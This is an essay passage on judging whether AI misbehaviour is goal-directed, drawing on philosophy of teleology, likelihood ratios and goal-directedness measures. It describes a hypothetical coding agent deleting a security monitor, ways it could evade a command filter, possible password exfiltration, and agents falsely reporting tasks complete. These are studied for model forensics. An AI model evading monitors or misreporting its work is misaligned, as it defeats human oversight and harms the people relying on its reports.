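# Means-end structure and persistence under obstacles as signs of goal-directed AI misbehavior

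## What it means to ask whether an AI failure had a goal behind it

Goal-directed misbehavior is harmful or forbidden conduct that an AI system engages in because of the outcome it leads to. Plenty of AI misbehavior has other causes. A system can delete a file or send out a confidential email because it misread an instruction, or because training gave it a habit that it applies in the wrong situation, and the record of its actions may look the same whether or not it had a goal. To tell these cases apart, investigators can look for three features: steps that build on one another, a switch to another method after a setback, and a single preference that appears across otherwise unrelated actions.

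In an invented example, a software company gives a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code by itself, the job of making a slow set of tests run faster. A small monitoring program on the same machine records every command the agent issues and sends the log to the security team. After forty minutes, the agent deletes the monitoring program. The tests speed up, the agent reports success, and someone on the security team eventually notices that the log has stopped.

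### Four explanations of one deletion

The agent may have been confused. It found a process using a lot of computing time, saw nothing about it in the project's documentation, and treated it as leftover debugging code. On this account, it was still trying to bring about the outcome the user had asked for but misunderstood what it was deleting, and a line explaining what the program was for would have prevented the deletion.

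The deletion could also have been a learned habit, a response that a situation triggers regardless of the result. Perhaps the agent cleared background processes before thousands of test runs in training and now does so before any test run, even on machines where this doesn't affect speed. Such a habit can have many steps. A quirk is narrower than a habit. It is a stable oddity that serves no outcome, such as deleting any file whose name starts with an underscore.

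A more worrying possibility is reckless task pursuit, in which the agent pursues the user's own goal by means the user would forbid. In this case, the agent would have read a notice that the monitor must stay, then removed the monitor anyway because it slowed the tests and the user had asked for fast tests.

Finally, the agent may have had a goal of its own that nobody assigned. For example, it may have been about to copy the company's passwords to an outside server, which the monitor would have reported. The faster tests would then be a by-product or a cover.

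A goal, as the term is used here, is an outcome that explains a system's actions because the actions would change if they no longer led to it. The term implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. The idea comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which contrasts a firm setting its prices with a rock that happens to block a pipe. The firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock stops the water now, but it would stay where it is if the pipe were wider.

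The confused agent also has a goal by this definition. It deleted the monitor to speed up the tests, and would have left it alone if deleting it would not have helped. It differs from the reckless agent in not knowing that the user would object. So evidence that an agent acted to bring about some outcome does not by itself rule out an honest mistake.

Other publications divide these cases differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind, separates misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, from mistakes, in which it causes harm without realizing it. This groups reckless pursuit of a task with pursuit of the system's own goal, and separates both from confusion. A learned habit fits neither category well, because it is triggered regardless of what the system knows. *Substantive Frontier Model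 Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a range from ordinary errors to lasting malign objectives, with harmful acts that advance "an assigned or learned objective" in the middle. In the case of the deleted monitor, the security team mainly needs to determine whether the objective was assigned or learned.

### Why the repair depends on the answer

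*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on model forensics (investigating after the fact why a model took a concerning action), uses nearly the same example. It argues that if the model was merely confused, a simple filter should be enough. The filter compares each command with a list of destructive patterns and holds any match until a user approves it. If the user refuses, a confused agent stops. A model that meant to subvert its oversight will get around the filter, so the company needs stronger and more expensive protection. For example, the agent could overwrite the monitor with an empty file or change a setting so that the monitor never starts, and neither command looks like a deletion.

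That contrast between confusion and subversion leaves out the reckless agent. If the filter keeps it from speeding up the tests, it has the same reason to look for a way around the filter as an agent trying to steal passwords. Whether a simple filter keeps working therefore depends mostly on whether the deletion serves an outcome the agent will go on pursuing. It matters more afterwards whether that outcome is the user's or the agent's own. Giving the reckless agent a permitted way to speed up the tests may well remove the problem, but an agent with a goal of its own could carry that goal into its next job, even if nobody there mentions tests.

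A company that mistakes subversion for confusion installs a filter that won't work. The opposite mistake leads it to spend heavily on a false alarm and makes the next warning harder to believe. The forensics post lists ten alarming behaviors for which researchers later found what it calls benign explanations, so skepticism about any single incident is reasonable. But the post uses "benign" broadly. One entry is a Claude model that used overly aggressive methods because its drive to complete the user's task outweighed the risks, and that kind of recklessness would still worry most security teams.

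### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop and connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes one turn of the loop. The model receives the user's request, the latest result from its surroundings and a summary of what has happened so far. It writes some reasoning and then an action, usually a snippet of code. The surrounding program runs the code and returns the result as input for the next turn. The run ends when the model writes an answer that contains no action.

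*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as what makes a system an agent, because with it the system can solve a problem in several steps and change strategy in response to results. The loop also makes it possible to ask about goals, since an observer has many chances to see what an agent does after a setback when it issues two hundred commands, but little chance when a model answers one question and stops.

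A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, then ground, and finally drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube" and a long justification. A model trained to reason before answering compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean.

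An investigator would naturally start with the chain of thought. If the agent that deleted the monitor wrote "this old logger is slowing things down," confusion becomes a more likely explanation. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, had human raters classify cases using this kind of text. They answered "yes" if any of the agent's reasoning suggested deliberate, goal-oriented action toward the harm, and "no" if the harm looked like an accident on the way to a harmless objective. Agreement among the raters across the study's four criteria was 0.453, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is modest for people reading the same transcripts, though the researchers considered it high enough for such a difficult task, and the raters had the most trouble with other criteria, such as whether a behavior was truly harmful.

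A model's stated reasoning is not fully reliable evidence of its goal. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper, calls the chain of thought a rich source of hypotheses that is not always faithful to what drives the behavior. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked a model to polish a funding pitch for a company whose files revealed that it sold surveillance technology, and the model often disclosed this to the investors. Removing the ethical content from the files reduced the disclosures more than any other single edit, yet ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. An agent's report on its finished work deserves similar caution. In a two-week laboratory trial that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, agents several times reported a task complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

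### Why training leaves every explanation open

The way developers build these systems doesn't strongly favor one explanation. Developers first train a model to imitate a very large amount of text, then refine it, in part through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and training makes the computations behind high-scoring attempts more influential. For a coding agent, the score might be the number of tests its code passes plus a rating from a second model. Finishing the task earns the reward, and how the agent finished affects the score only if someone has built in a check for it.

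*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three kinds of system that such a process can produce. The first pursues the reward itself. The second has an unrelated long-term aim and scores well so that it will be deployed and can act on that aim. The third is a patchwork of narrow drives and rote patterns, each of which happened to score well in some part of training. The first two have goals of their own, since no user assigned either outcome, while the patchwork may consist largely of learned habits. All three can earn top scores, and a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out that the best-scoring versions motivate the same behavior. Training can also produce recklessness, because it discourages following an instruction wherever breaking it earns a higher score.

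It is disputed whether training tends to produce a patchwork of habits, a few narrow drives, or more general motivations. A patchwork of habits does badly in unfamiliar situations, so training across many different environments should favor more general motivations. But developers may use only a handful of scoring methods, in which case one narrow drive for each method would be enough. Much of current models' behavior also still comes from the text they first imitated, and they probably finish training without ever having discovered some of the cheats that would have been rewarded. None of these arguments is decisive, so judging whether a failure had a goal behind it depends mainly on what the particular agent did.

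### Three features and what they are worth

Behavior has means-end structure when a system takes earlier steps because they make a later outcome possible, as when someone fetches a ladder to clean the gutter. Replanning is choosing a new route to the same outcome after an obstacle blocks the old one. A commuter who takes the ferry because the bridge is shut is replanning, while someone who keeps rattling a locked door is only repeating a failed step. The third feature is a common preference across unrelated actions. A man who skips the office party, eats lunch at his desk and takes the long way to the printer may be avoiding one colleague, or he may have a separate reason for each action.

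Each feature is evidence, and evidence comes in degrees. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another:

P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)

The vertical bar means "given," so the top line of the fraction is the probability of the observation if explanation A is true. Suppose the filter blocks the deletion and the agent then tries to disable the monitor by another method. With made-up numbers:

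An agent pursuing an outcome does this in 60% of runs, while an agent acting from habit does it in 10%. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 in favor of the agent pursuing an outcome.

A ratio of 1 means that the observation does not help separate the two explanations, however alarming it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of Sally Clark, whom a British court convicted of murdering her two infant sons after a pediatrician testified that the chance of two such natural deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. An appeal later reversed the conviction. Part of what went wrong was the comparison, because both boys would have died whether the cause was natural or their mother had killed them, so the bare fact of two deaths has a ratio of 1 between those explanations. Similarly, the monitor would be gone whether the agent deleted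 it out of confusion or in pursuit of a goal of its own. Evidence that separates these explanations has to come from what the agent did before and after the deletion, and from what it would have done had things been different.

A likelihood ratio of 6 multiplies the investigator's prior odds of a goal by six, which doesn't necessarily make the odds six to one. If habit causes most such deletions, it may still be the more likely explanation. Overlooking this is the prosecutor's fallacy, in which someone hears "an agent acting from habit would rarely do this" and concludes "this agent was probably not acting from habit." The second statement doesn't follow from the first and may be false.

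Whether an agent has a goal and which goal it has are separate questions, and an observation can be strong evidence on one but almost none on the other. If the agent tries a second way of disabling the monitor, it is less likely to be acting out of mere habit. But if an agent trying to speed up tests and an agent trying to steal passwords would each try that second way in 60% of runs, the likelihood ratio between the two goals is 1, so the second attempt doesn't help distinguish them.

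## Definitions of goal-directed behavior, from persistence and plasticity to formal measures

The idea that trying another route after being blocked points to a goal is older than computers. In *The Principles of Psychology, Volume 1* (1890), the psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never travel around its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he soon climbs it or finds another way to reach her. The passage, reprinted in the Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, also compares air bubbles with a frog at the bottom of a pail of water. An inverted jar traps the rising bubbles, while the frog explores until it finds its way down and around the rim.

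William James concluded that iron filings drawn to a magnet follow a fixed path, whereas Romeo will change his path to reach Juliet. The two look alike until something blocks them, so an investigator learns little about an AI's goals from a run without obstacles.

### From feedback to persistence and plasticity

James did not explain how a physical system could keep its end fixed while its path varied. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed a mechanism in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Their essay grew out of a failed wartime project to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell reached it, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Their main example of a machine with a purpose was a torpedo that homes in on a ship by negative feedback. The gap between where the torpedo is heading and where the ship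 is controls the rudder, and the rudder's movement shrinks the gap. A clock doesn't count as a machine with a purpose in this sense because, although people build clocks for a purpose, a clock's own movement doesn't work toward any final condition.

Their definition of purposeful behavior was looser than their mechanism. It covered any behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a final condition, wording they admitted was vague. They also included a snake's strike at a frog, even though the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it.

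Later philosophers tried to describe the behavior in a way that would cover torpedoes, animals and people alike. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace the main steps. Gerd Sommerhoff required that a system modify its behavior in relation to its target, and Richard Braithwaite required movement toward the goal under a variety of circumstances. In the 1970s Ernest Nagel brought these ideas together with the feedback tradition. The classical account that came out of this work has two conditions. A system is directed toward an outcome G if:

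1. it reaches G from many starting points or by different routes (plasticity), and
2. within limits, it corrects its course toward G after a disturbance (persistence).

Nagel's standard example was the water content of blood, which stays at about 90%. When a person drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the level returns to normal. The biologist E. S. Russell had a similar rule for living things: "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it" (quoted in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*).

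In 2020, Lee and McShea, two biologists at Duke University, proposed ways to measure persistence and plasticity. Their measure of persistence is how much more likely than chance an object is to move toward the goal after a disturbance. An object drifting at random along a line moves toward the goal half the time, so only the excess over half counts. Their measure of plasticity is how much more an object's path lengthens when it starts further from the goal than the path of an object that heads straight there. Lee and McShea applied both measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient. They concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that its two components are partly independent. They set no threshold above which a system has a goal, and their measures need many trajectories, so a single recording of one AI agent would not be enough.

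Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that the direction in goal-directed behavior comes from "fields" outside the object. For the bacterium, the field is the chemical gradient, and for a person groping for a light switch in the dark, it is the shape of the wall. If that is right, much of what keeps a coding agent on course is in its surroundings, such as the error messages and test results it gets after each command.

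### A marble, a thermostat and the Holy Grail

The best-known problem for the two conditions is a marble in a bowl. A marble released anywhere on the side ends up at the bottom, so it has plasticity. It returns there after being flicked, so it has persistence, but nobody thinks it has a goal. The same is true of a pendulum and many other systems that settle into equilibrium. Bedau reports in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that Nagel himself accepted that if all of these counted, the concept would apply to nearly everything and would be superfluous.

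A thermostat is harder to classify. Lee and McShea count a house with a thermostat as goal-directed, though it moves between temperatures instead of locations. If someone opens a window, the furnace runs longer to bring the house back to 20 degrees, and the house reaches 20 whether it starts at 10 or 15.

The definition of a goal from the previous section is narrower, because it requires the actions to change if they no longer lead to the outcome. The thermostat and the marble both correct for disturbances, but neither meets this definition, because they don't drop an action that has stopped working. If a duct comes loose and all the warm air goes outdoors, the thermostat will run the furnace all winter, because it responds to the temperature reading and not to whether the furnace is warming the house. The engineer who designed the thermostat had a goal, but the thermostat itself does not.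 If a card blocks the marble, the marble rests against it, much as James's filings do.

Bennett's definition in *Cognitive ethology* falls between these two. An animal has eating as its goal if, whenever some action within its power would lead to eating, it reliably takes that action. For example, it kills or climbs when doing so would get it food. This requires more varied behavior than the marble's. But it doesn't require the animal to stop when the action becomes useless, so the thermostat can still qualify, with a very small repertoire.

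The last case shows that the classical account can also be too strict. A knight spends his life searching for the Holy Grail, which doesn't exist. He clearly has a goal, but he can't reach it from any starting point, and no signal from the Grail can correct his course. Lee and McShea credit the philosopher Israel Scheffler with raising this problem for feedback theories in 1959. Douglas Ehring later raised a related problem for Nagel's account, which excludes impossible goals because it requires that a system be able to attain its goal.

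One way to account for the knight is to require less success. Babcock and McShea (2023) point out in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* that "trying" implies the possibility of failure. A lion chasing a gazelle, for example, usually fails. Requiring less success works for the lion, which sometimes succeeds, but not for the knight, who can't. His actions depend on where he thinks the Grail is. If a hermit convinces him that it lies in the next valley, he'll turn his horse around. So the test has to be whether a system would act differently if its own information indicated that its actions no longer led to the outcome. This matters for AI agents too, since an agent can search a disk for a password file that its testers never created.

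### Nagel's reply and why it fails

Nagel tried to exclude the marble with a third condition. Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, summarizes it as a requirement that the variables controlling the process be independent of one another over their normal range. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls the condition "somewhat obscure" but explains that it was meant to rule out processes that simply follow from physical law.

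Nagel's example of a system that passes was a steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. The spread of the arms and the speed of the engine are linked only because someone connected the governor to the engine. If it were disconnected, any spread would be compatible with any speed. The marble seems to have no such connection to remove, because the laws of physics determine the force pulling it back from its position on the side of the bowl.

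It is hard to say which variables have to be independent, and Bedau works through the options. If the system needs only two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because the band's length changes with the temperature, which is independent of gravity. If it needs two independent forces that restore it to its goal, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies when there is a magnet underneath it. If the two restoring forces must also be coordinated with each other, the magnetic pendulum no longer qualifies, but neither does Nagel's own example of the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water level and not to each other.

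Requiring the disturbance to be independent of the correction would exclude working goal-directed systems, because their corrections match the disturbances. Nagel's final version made an exception for links that the system's own structure creates, as in the governor. But this exception also covers the marble in the bowl, because without the bowl's structure a push would not produce a force that returns the marble to the center. Bedau also considers requiring the link between disturbance and correction to be complicated and indirect, and gives as a counterexample a pendulum that has no goal even though its length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

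So the reply doesn't work, at least in any of these versions. Bedau himself argues that the marble's behavior lacks value, since its return to the bottom isn't good for anyone. If a creature had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the marble's movements would contribute to a goal, because balance is good for the creature. This account fits organisms and tools fairly well. It is much less useful for investigating an AI system, because nobody can say confidently whether an AI system has interests, and a security team shouldn't have to settle that before asking whether the agent was trying to get the passwords.

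In discussing a different argument of Nagel's, Okasha separates the question of what makes something goal-directed from the question of how an observer can tell. The marble is persistent and plastic without being goal-directed, so these properties don't make something goal-directed. They can still be good evidence of it, depending on what else might explain the behavior. Gravity fully explains the marble's return to the bottom, so the return isn't evidence of a goal. The behavior of the agent that deleted the monitor might be explained by something like habit or confusion, but neither makes a second, different attempt nearly as predictable as gravity makes the marble's return.

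### Dennett's intentional stance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it is useful for predicting what the system will do. An observer can predict a system's behavior from its parts and the laws that govern them, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or from beliefs and goals, which he calls the intentional stance.

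This handles the hard cases well. Anyone who knows the shape of the bowl can predict where the marble will go, and adding that the marble wants to be at the bottom doesn't improve the prediction. The knight's goal predicts which way he will ride even though there is no Grail. Saying that the thermostat "wants the house at 20 degrees" is a handy summary of its wiring, but it predicts no better than the wiring does, and worse once the duct comes loose.

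Dennett's account also changes what a goal is. Nagel treats having a goal as a fact about how a system's parts are organized, whereas for Dennett there is nothing more to having a goal than that attributing it predicts the system's behavior well. One problem with Dennett's view is that if two goals predict the behavior equally well, neither seems to be the real one. Another is that talk of goals is more useful to an observer who doesn't understand the system's mechanism than to an engineer who does, so the system may appear to have more of a goal the less one knows about it.

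Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) formalize the two stances in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a "device" by the output it gives for each input, and an "agent" by the function it optimizes. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's behavior alone, the probability that it is one or the other. They demonstrate this on the path of an object through a small grid.

A made-up example shows how the comparison works. A robot crosses a room toward a door on its right. One model is a device that moves right, and the other is an agent that moves toward the door. Each model allows for a wrong step 10% of the time. Every step to the right then has a probability of 0.9 under both models, so the likelihood ratio is 1, however long the robot keeps going. Now start the robot on the other side of the door. If it steps left:

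0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in favor of the agent

Two such steps give a ratio of 81. This ratio is a numerical measure of plasticity, and it also shows why the starting point matters only if it varies.

A device with a longer list of rules, such as "right on this side of the door, left on that side," predicts the robot's moves just as well as the agent description does. The agent description is favored only if longer descriptions are given lower odds from the start. With a hundred starting squares, the device needs up to a hundred entries while the agent description remains one line long, so the agent description usually comes out more probable. But a large language model has room for a very long list. The collection of separate habits that training may leave in a model is a device of this kind, and people disagree about how likely it was to begin with.

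### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues developed the same idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which investigators can compute for any outcome they want to test. MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues the outcome than by guessing at random.

The first step is to choose a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things could turn out. The second is to build a family of models of a system that pursues high utility, ranging from hopeless to perfect. Each model is as random as it can be given its average success, so that it assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) The last step is to find the model in the family that best predicts what the system actually does and to compare it with blind guessing:

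MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here m is a model from the family, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all the decisions the system makes. E is the average over the system's actual behavior. In the models for a single decision, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β measures how reliably the system picks the better option, and β = 0 means it picks at random.

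Take a mouse with two actions. Cheese appears on its left or its right with equal probability, and the mouse goes toward the cheese 90% of the time. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best model also goes toward the cheese 90% of the time, which corresponds to β = ln 3, or about 1.1. With natural logarithms:

Best model: 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325

Guessing: ln 0.5 = −0.693

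MEG: −0.325 − (−0.693) = 0.368

Assuming that the mouse is trying to get the cheese gives a predictive gain of 0.37 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum possible with two actions. The mouse in the original paper's example succeeds 80% of the time and scores only 0.19.

A mouse that always goes left out of habit, and finds cheese half the time, correctly scores 0 because no cheese-seeking model predicts its behavior better than a coin flip. But if the experimenters always put the cheese on the left, the same habit scores the full 0.69. The formula separates habit from pursuit only if the situations vary enough for the two to produce different behavior.

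MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is always zero for an outcome the system cannot affect. Oddly, a mouse that runs away from the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37, the same as one that runs toward it 90% of the time. This is because the score reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's movements are unrelated to the cheese, and avoiding the cheese takes as much care as finding it. They note that the score could be made negative for systems that do worse than chance.

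They also tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal area without being blown off a cliff. As they widened the goal area from one square to four, a perfect agent's score for that goal fell. Many different behaviors succeed at an easy goal, so success is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it. Likewise, in an AI incident, if half the commands an agent could plausibly run would have stopped the monitor, the monitor stopping is very weak evidence that the agent intended it.

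Computing the measure requires running different behaviors in the same environment, so a recorded transcript is not enough. The result also depends heavily on which outcomes investigators think to test. Nearly any consistent system scores the maximum if the outcome is defined as its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be pointless. In the case of the deleted monitor, the security team could compute one score for short test times and another for a disabled monitor. But if the team never thought to check whether passwords were being sent out, it would have no score for the goal that mattered most.

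### Correcting for ability

A low score can also mean that a system is trying and isn't very good. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as the willingness to use one's capabilities toward a given goal:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

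Suppose random stacking produces towers of 15 centimeters on average, and a model that could reach 17 using its full ability actually reaches 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75, and a model that used its full ability would score 1 even if it were bad at stacking.

Finding out what a model could do is difficult, so the study used tasks that break down into parts, tested each part separately, and then simulated a system that applies the model's skill at each part to the whole task. All the tasks involved stacking three to five blocks. In the first, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower, and it could measure each block as often as it liked with a tool that made random errors. In the second, the model was given the heights and had to plan two towers as equal in height as possible. In the third, it also had to build those towers, while 20% of its actions were replaced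 with random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared in the feedback. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

The evaluation covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per setting. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both still appeared to fall somewhat short on tasks that involved measuring. The typical failure was corner-cutting. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them several times, and went ahead with a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

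The models ranked roughly the same across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about a model. As a check, the researchers tested persistence directly by having each model build a tower of 15 blocks that fell down once it reached a certain height. The model could then rebuild or give up. Willingness to rebuild matched the main ranking except among the Gemini models. Another check counted how many measurements a model took when it could stop at any time, but some of the weaker models got stuck in loops, repeating the same command because the recent text was full of it. This is an effect of context momentum, a language model's tendency to continue whatever course its recent text already shows, and the count alone can't distinguish it from dedication to the task.

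These models are now well behind the best ones, and the researchers left out models trained to reason at length because they kept inventing the environment's responses. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current agents. Investigators can still use the method to examine whether an agent stopped after a setback because it didn't care about the outcome or because it had no idea what else to try.

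The method measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and that background goal would lower its score on block stacking. This is a serious gap when looking for misbehavior, because an agent that recklessly pursues the assigned task would score high, and so would one that does the task well as a cover for something else.

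### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a goal-directedness score from such a measure describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. Some of their premises are much stronger than others.

Behavior can't reveal whether a mouse wants cheese if the mouse's actions don't affect whether it gets any. In a grid with no cheese, for example, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. The same problem arises with a stone in place of the mouse, since the stone can't move, and with a black hole in place of the cheese, since the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns.

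MEG is zero in the first two cases. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed. But the score measures the amount of evidence for goal-directedness, not a percentage of the maximum, so zero means there is no evidence. MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness. The formula from Everitt and colleagues does worse with the stone, where it gives zero divided by zero. Experimenters could test the mouse by putting cheese in the grid. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves call these problems technical and easy to address.

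The next premise, about granularity, is more troublesome. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Any description of a goal can be made more specific by adding a clause, such as "but not cream cheese", and it is hard to say in general how to tell a goal with the extra clause from one without it.

Experiments can answer many of these questions. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water over the course of a day. In nature, the amount of light varies with other things that affect their survival, probably including the danger from predators. Experiments with artificial light can separate the light from these other factors, and the plankton respond mainly to the light. Swapping the cheese would work the same way. No series of experiments will settle every detail of an agent's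 goal, but an investigator mainly needs to know about large differences, such as whether the agent was after faster tests or stolen passwords. Whether it wanted all the passwords or only the recent ones matters very little.

MEG's third premise is that the system is the only decision-maker, in an environment that doesn't react to it strategically. If two mice are competing for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that heads away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

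This is a limitation of the formula, especially for agents that work in teams. It isn't a reason to think that the mice have no goals. As Rajcic and Søgaard write, "Absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence." An investigator testing one agent in a sealed environment can avoid much of the problem by holding everything else constant.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system instead of at its behavior won't identify its goal either, because different internal arrangements can produce the same pursuit and because a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

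That result is weaker than it looks, because the classifier had only the raw weights, while the work they are criticizing used activations, the values a network computes as it runs. Failing to read goals from weights doesn't show that nobody can read them from activations. Their more interesting evidence is from biology, a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. If AI systems work like that, someone looking for a stored goal might find nothing in a system that pursues one effectively.

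The final premise comes from Dennett. If a goal is just whatever interpretation predicts behavior well, several interpretations can be equally good, and there is no single fact for a measure to capture. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that people who use Dennett's theory to justify their measure can't also claim that the measure detects something inside the system.

Researchers can accept this and still use the measures. If one goal predicts what an agent will do in new situations and another doesn't, that difference is useful whether or not there is a further fact about which goal the agent really has. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

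## Means-end structure: telling a plan from a learned sequence of steps

To find out whether a series of actions has means-end structure, an investigator can ask whether the system would drop each step if it learned that the step was useless for the later outcome. Someone who wants a ladder to clean the gutter will leave it in the shed if they know that the rungs are broken or that rain has already washed the gutter clean. Someone who hasn't noticed the broken rungs will still fetch the ladder, and fetching it is still a means, because the test depends on the person's own information.

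Many sequences end in a useful outcome without having a means-end structure. William James wrote about absent-minded people who go to their bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and finally get into bed. On any other night, an observer would have said they undressed in order to go to sleep. The slip suggests that removing one garment triggered removing the next.

The coding agent from the earlier example might list the running processes, pause the tests, delete the monitor and restart the tests. The tests would then run faster, whether or not the agent took any of these steps for that reason. If it would also delete the monitor on a machine where this saved no time, the deletion wasn't a means to faster tests. It could still be a means to stealing passwords unobserved, so ruling out one goal doesn't prove that a step is a habit.

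### The wasp and the cricket

The standard example of a sequence that only looks like a plan is the behavior of the Sphex, a digger wasp. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, the female paralyzes a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside, as if to check the burrow. She then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes inside again. On one occasion this happened forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behavior that seems intelligent.

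If the story is right, the second visit fails the test. A wasp that went inside to find out whether the burrow was safe would skip that visit, because it had just checked. Instead, each step seems to trigger the next.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the experiment in 1879. Wasps in his first colony repeated the visit for as long as he kept trying, but wasps in a second colony soon began dragging the cricket straight in. Wasps in a third colony behaved like those in the first. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried it on one wasp over several days, and each time she stopped making the visit after four to seven moves. A 1931 book among Wooldridge's references gave both results in a single paragraph, but Wooldridge reported only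 the forty repetitions.

In a 1985 study, the most systematic Keijzer found, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, while ten stopped repeating it and dragged the prey in. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

It's also unclear that the repeated visit is useless. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some wasps of a related species use the trip inside to turn around so they can grab the prey. To skip the visit, such a wasp would have to learn a new way of turning. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive because badly positioned prey can easily get stuck when the wasp pulls it into the nest.

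The cricket experiment is a poor test unless the experimenter knows why the wasp rechecks its burrow. The same goes for AI agents. A coding agent that reruns every test after changing one line may look like it is mindlessly repeating a routine, but it may have a good reason, since one line can break a program.

### Testing whether a rat presses a lever for the food

In the 1980s, psychologists found a cleaner way to test for means-end structure. In an outcome devaluation experiment, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then let it eat the same pellets away from the lever and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few rounds, the rat largely stops eating the pellets. Finally, the experimenters give it the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

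Withholding the pellets in the last stage is essential because, if pressing still produced them, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty. If it presses less without them, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are no longer worth having.

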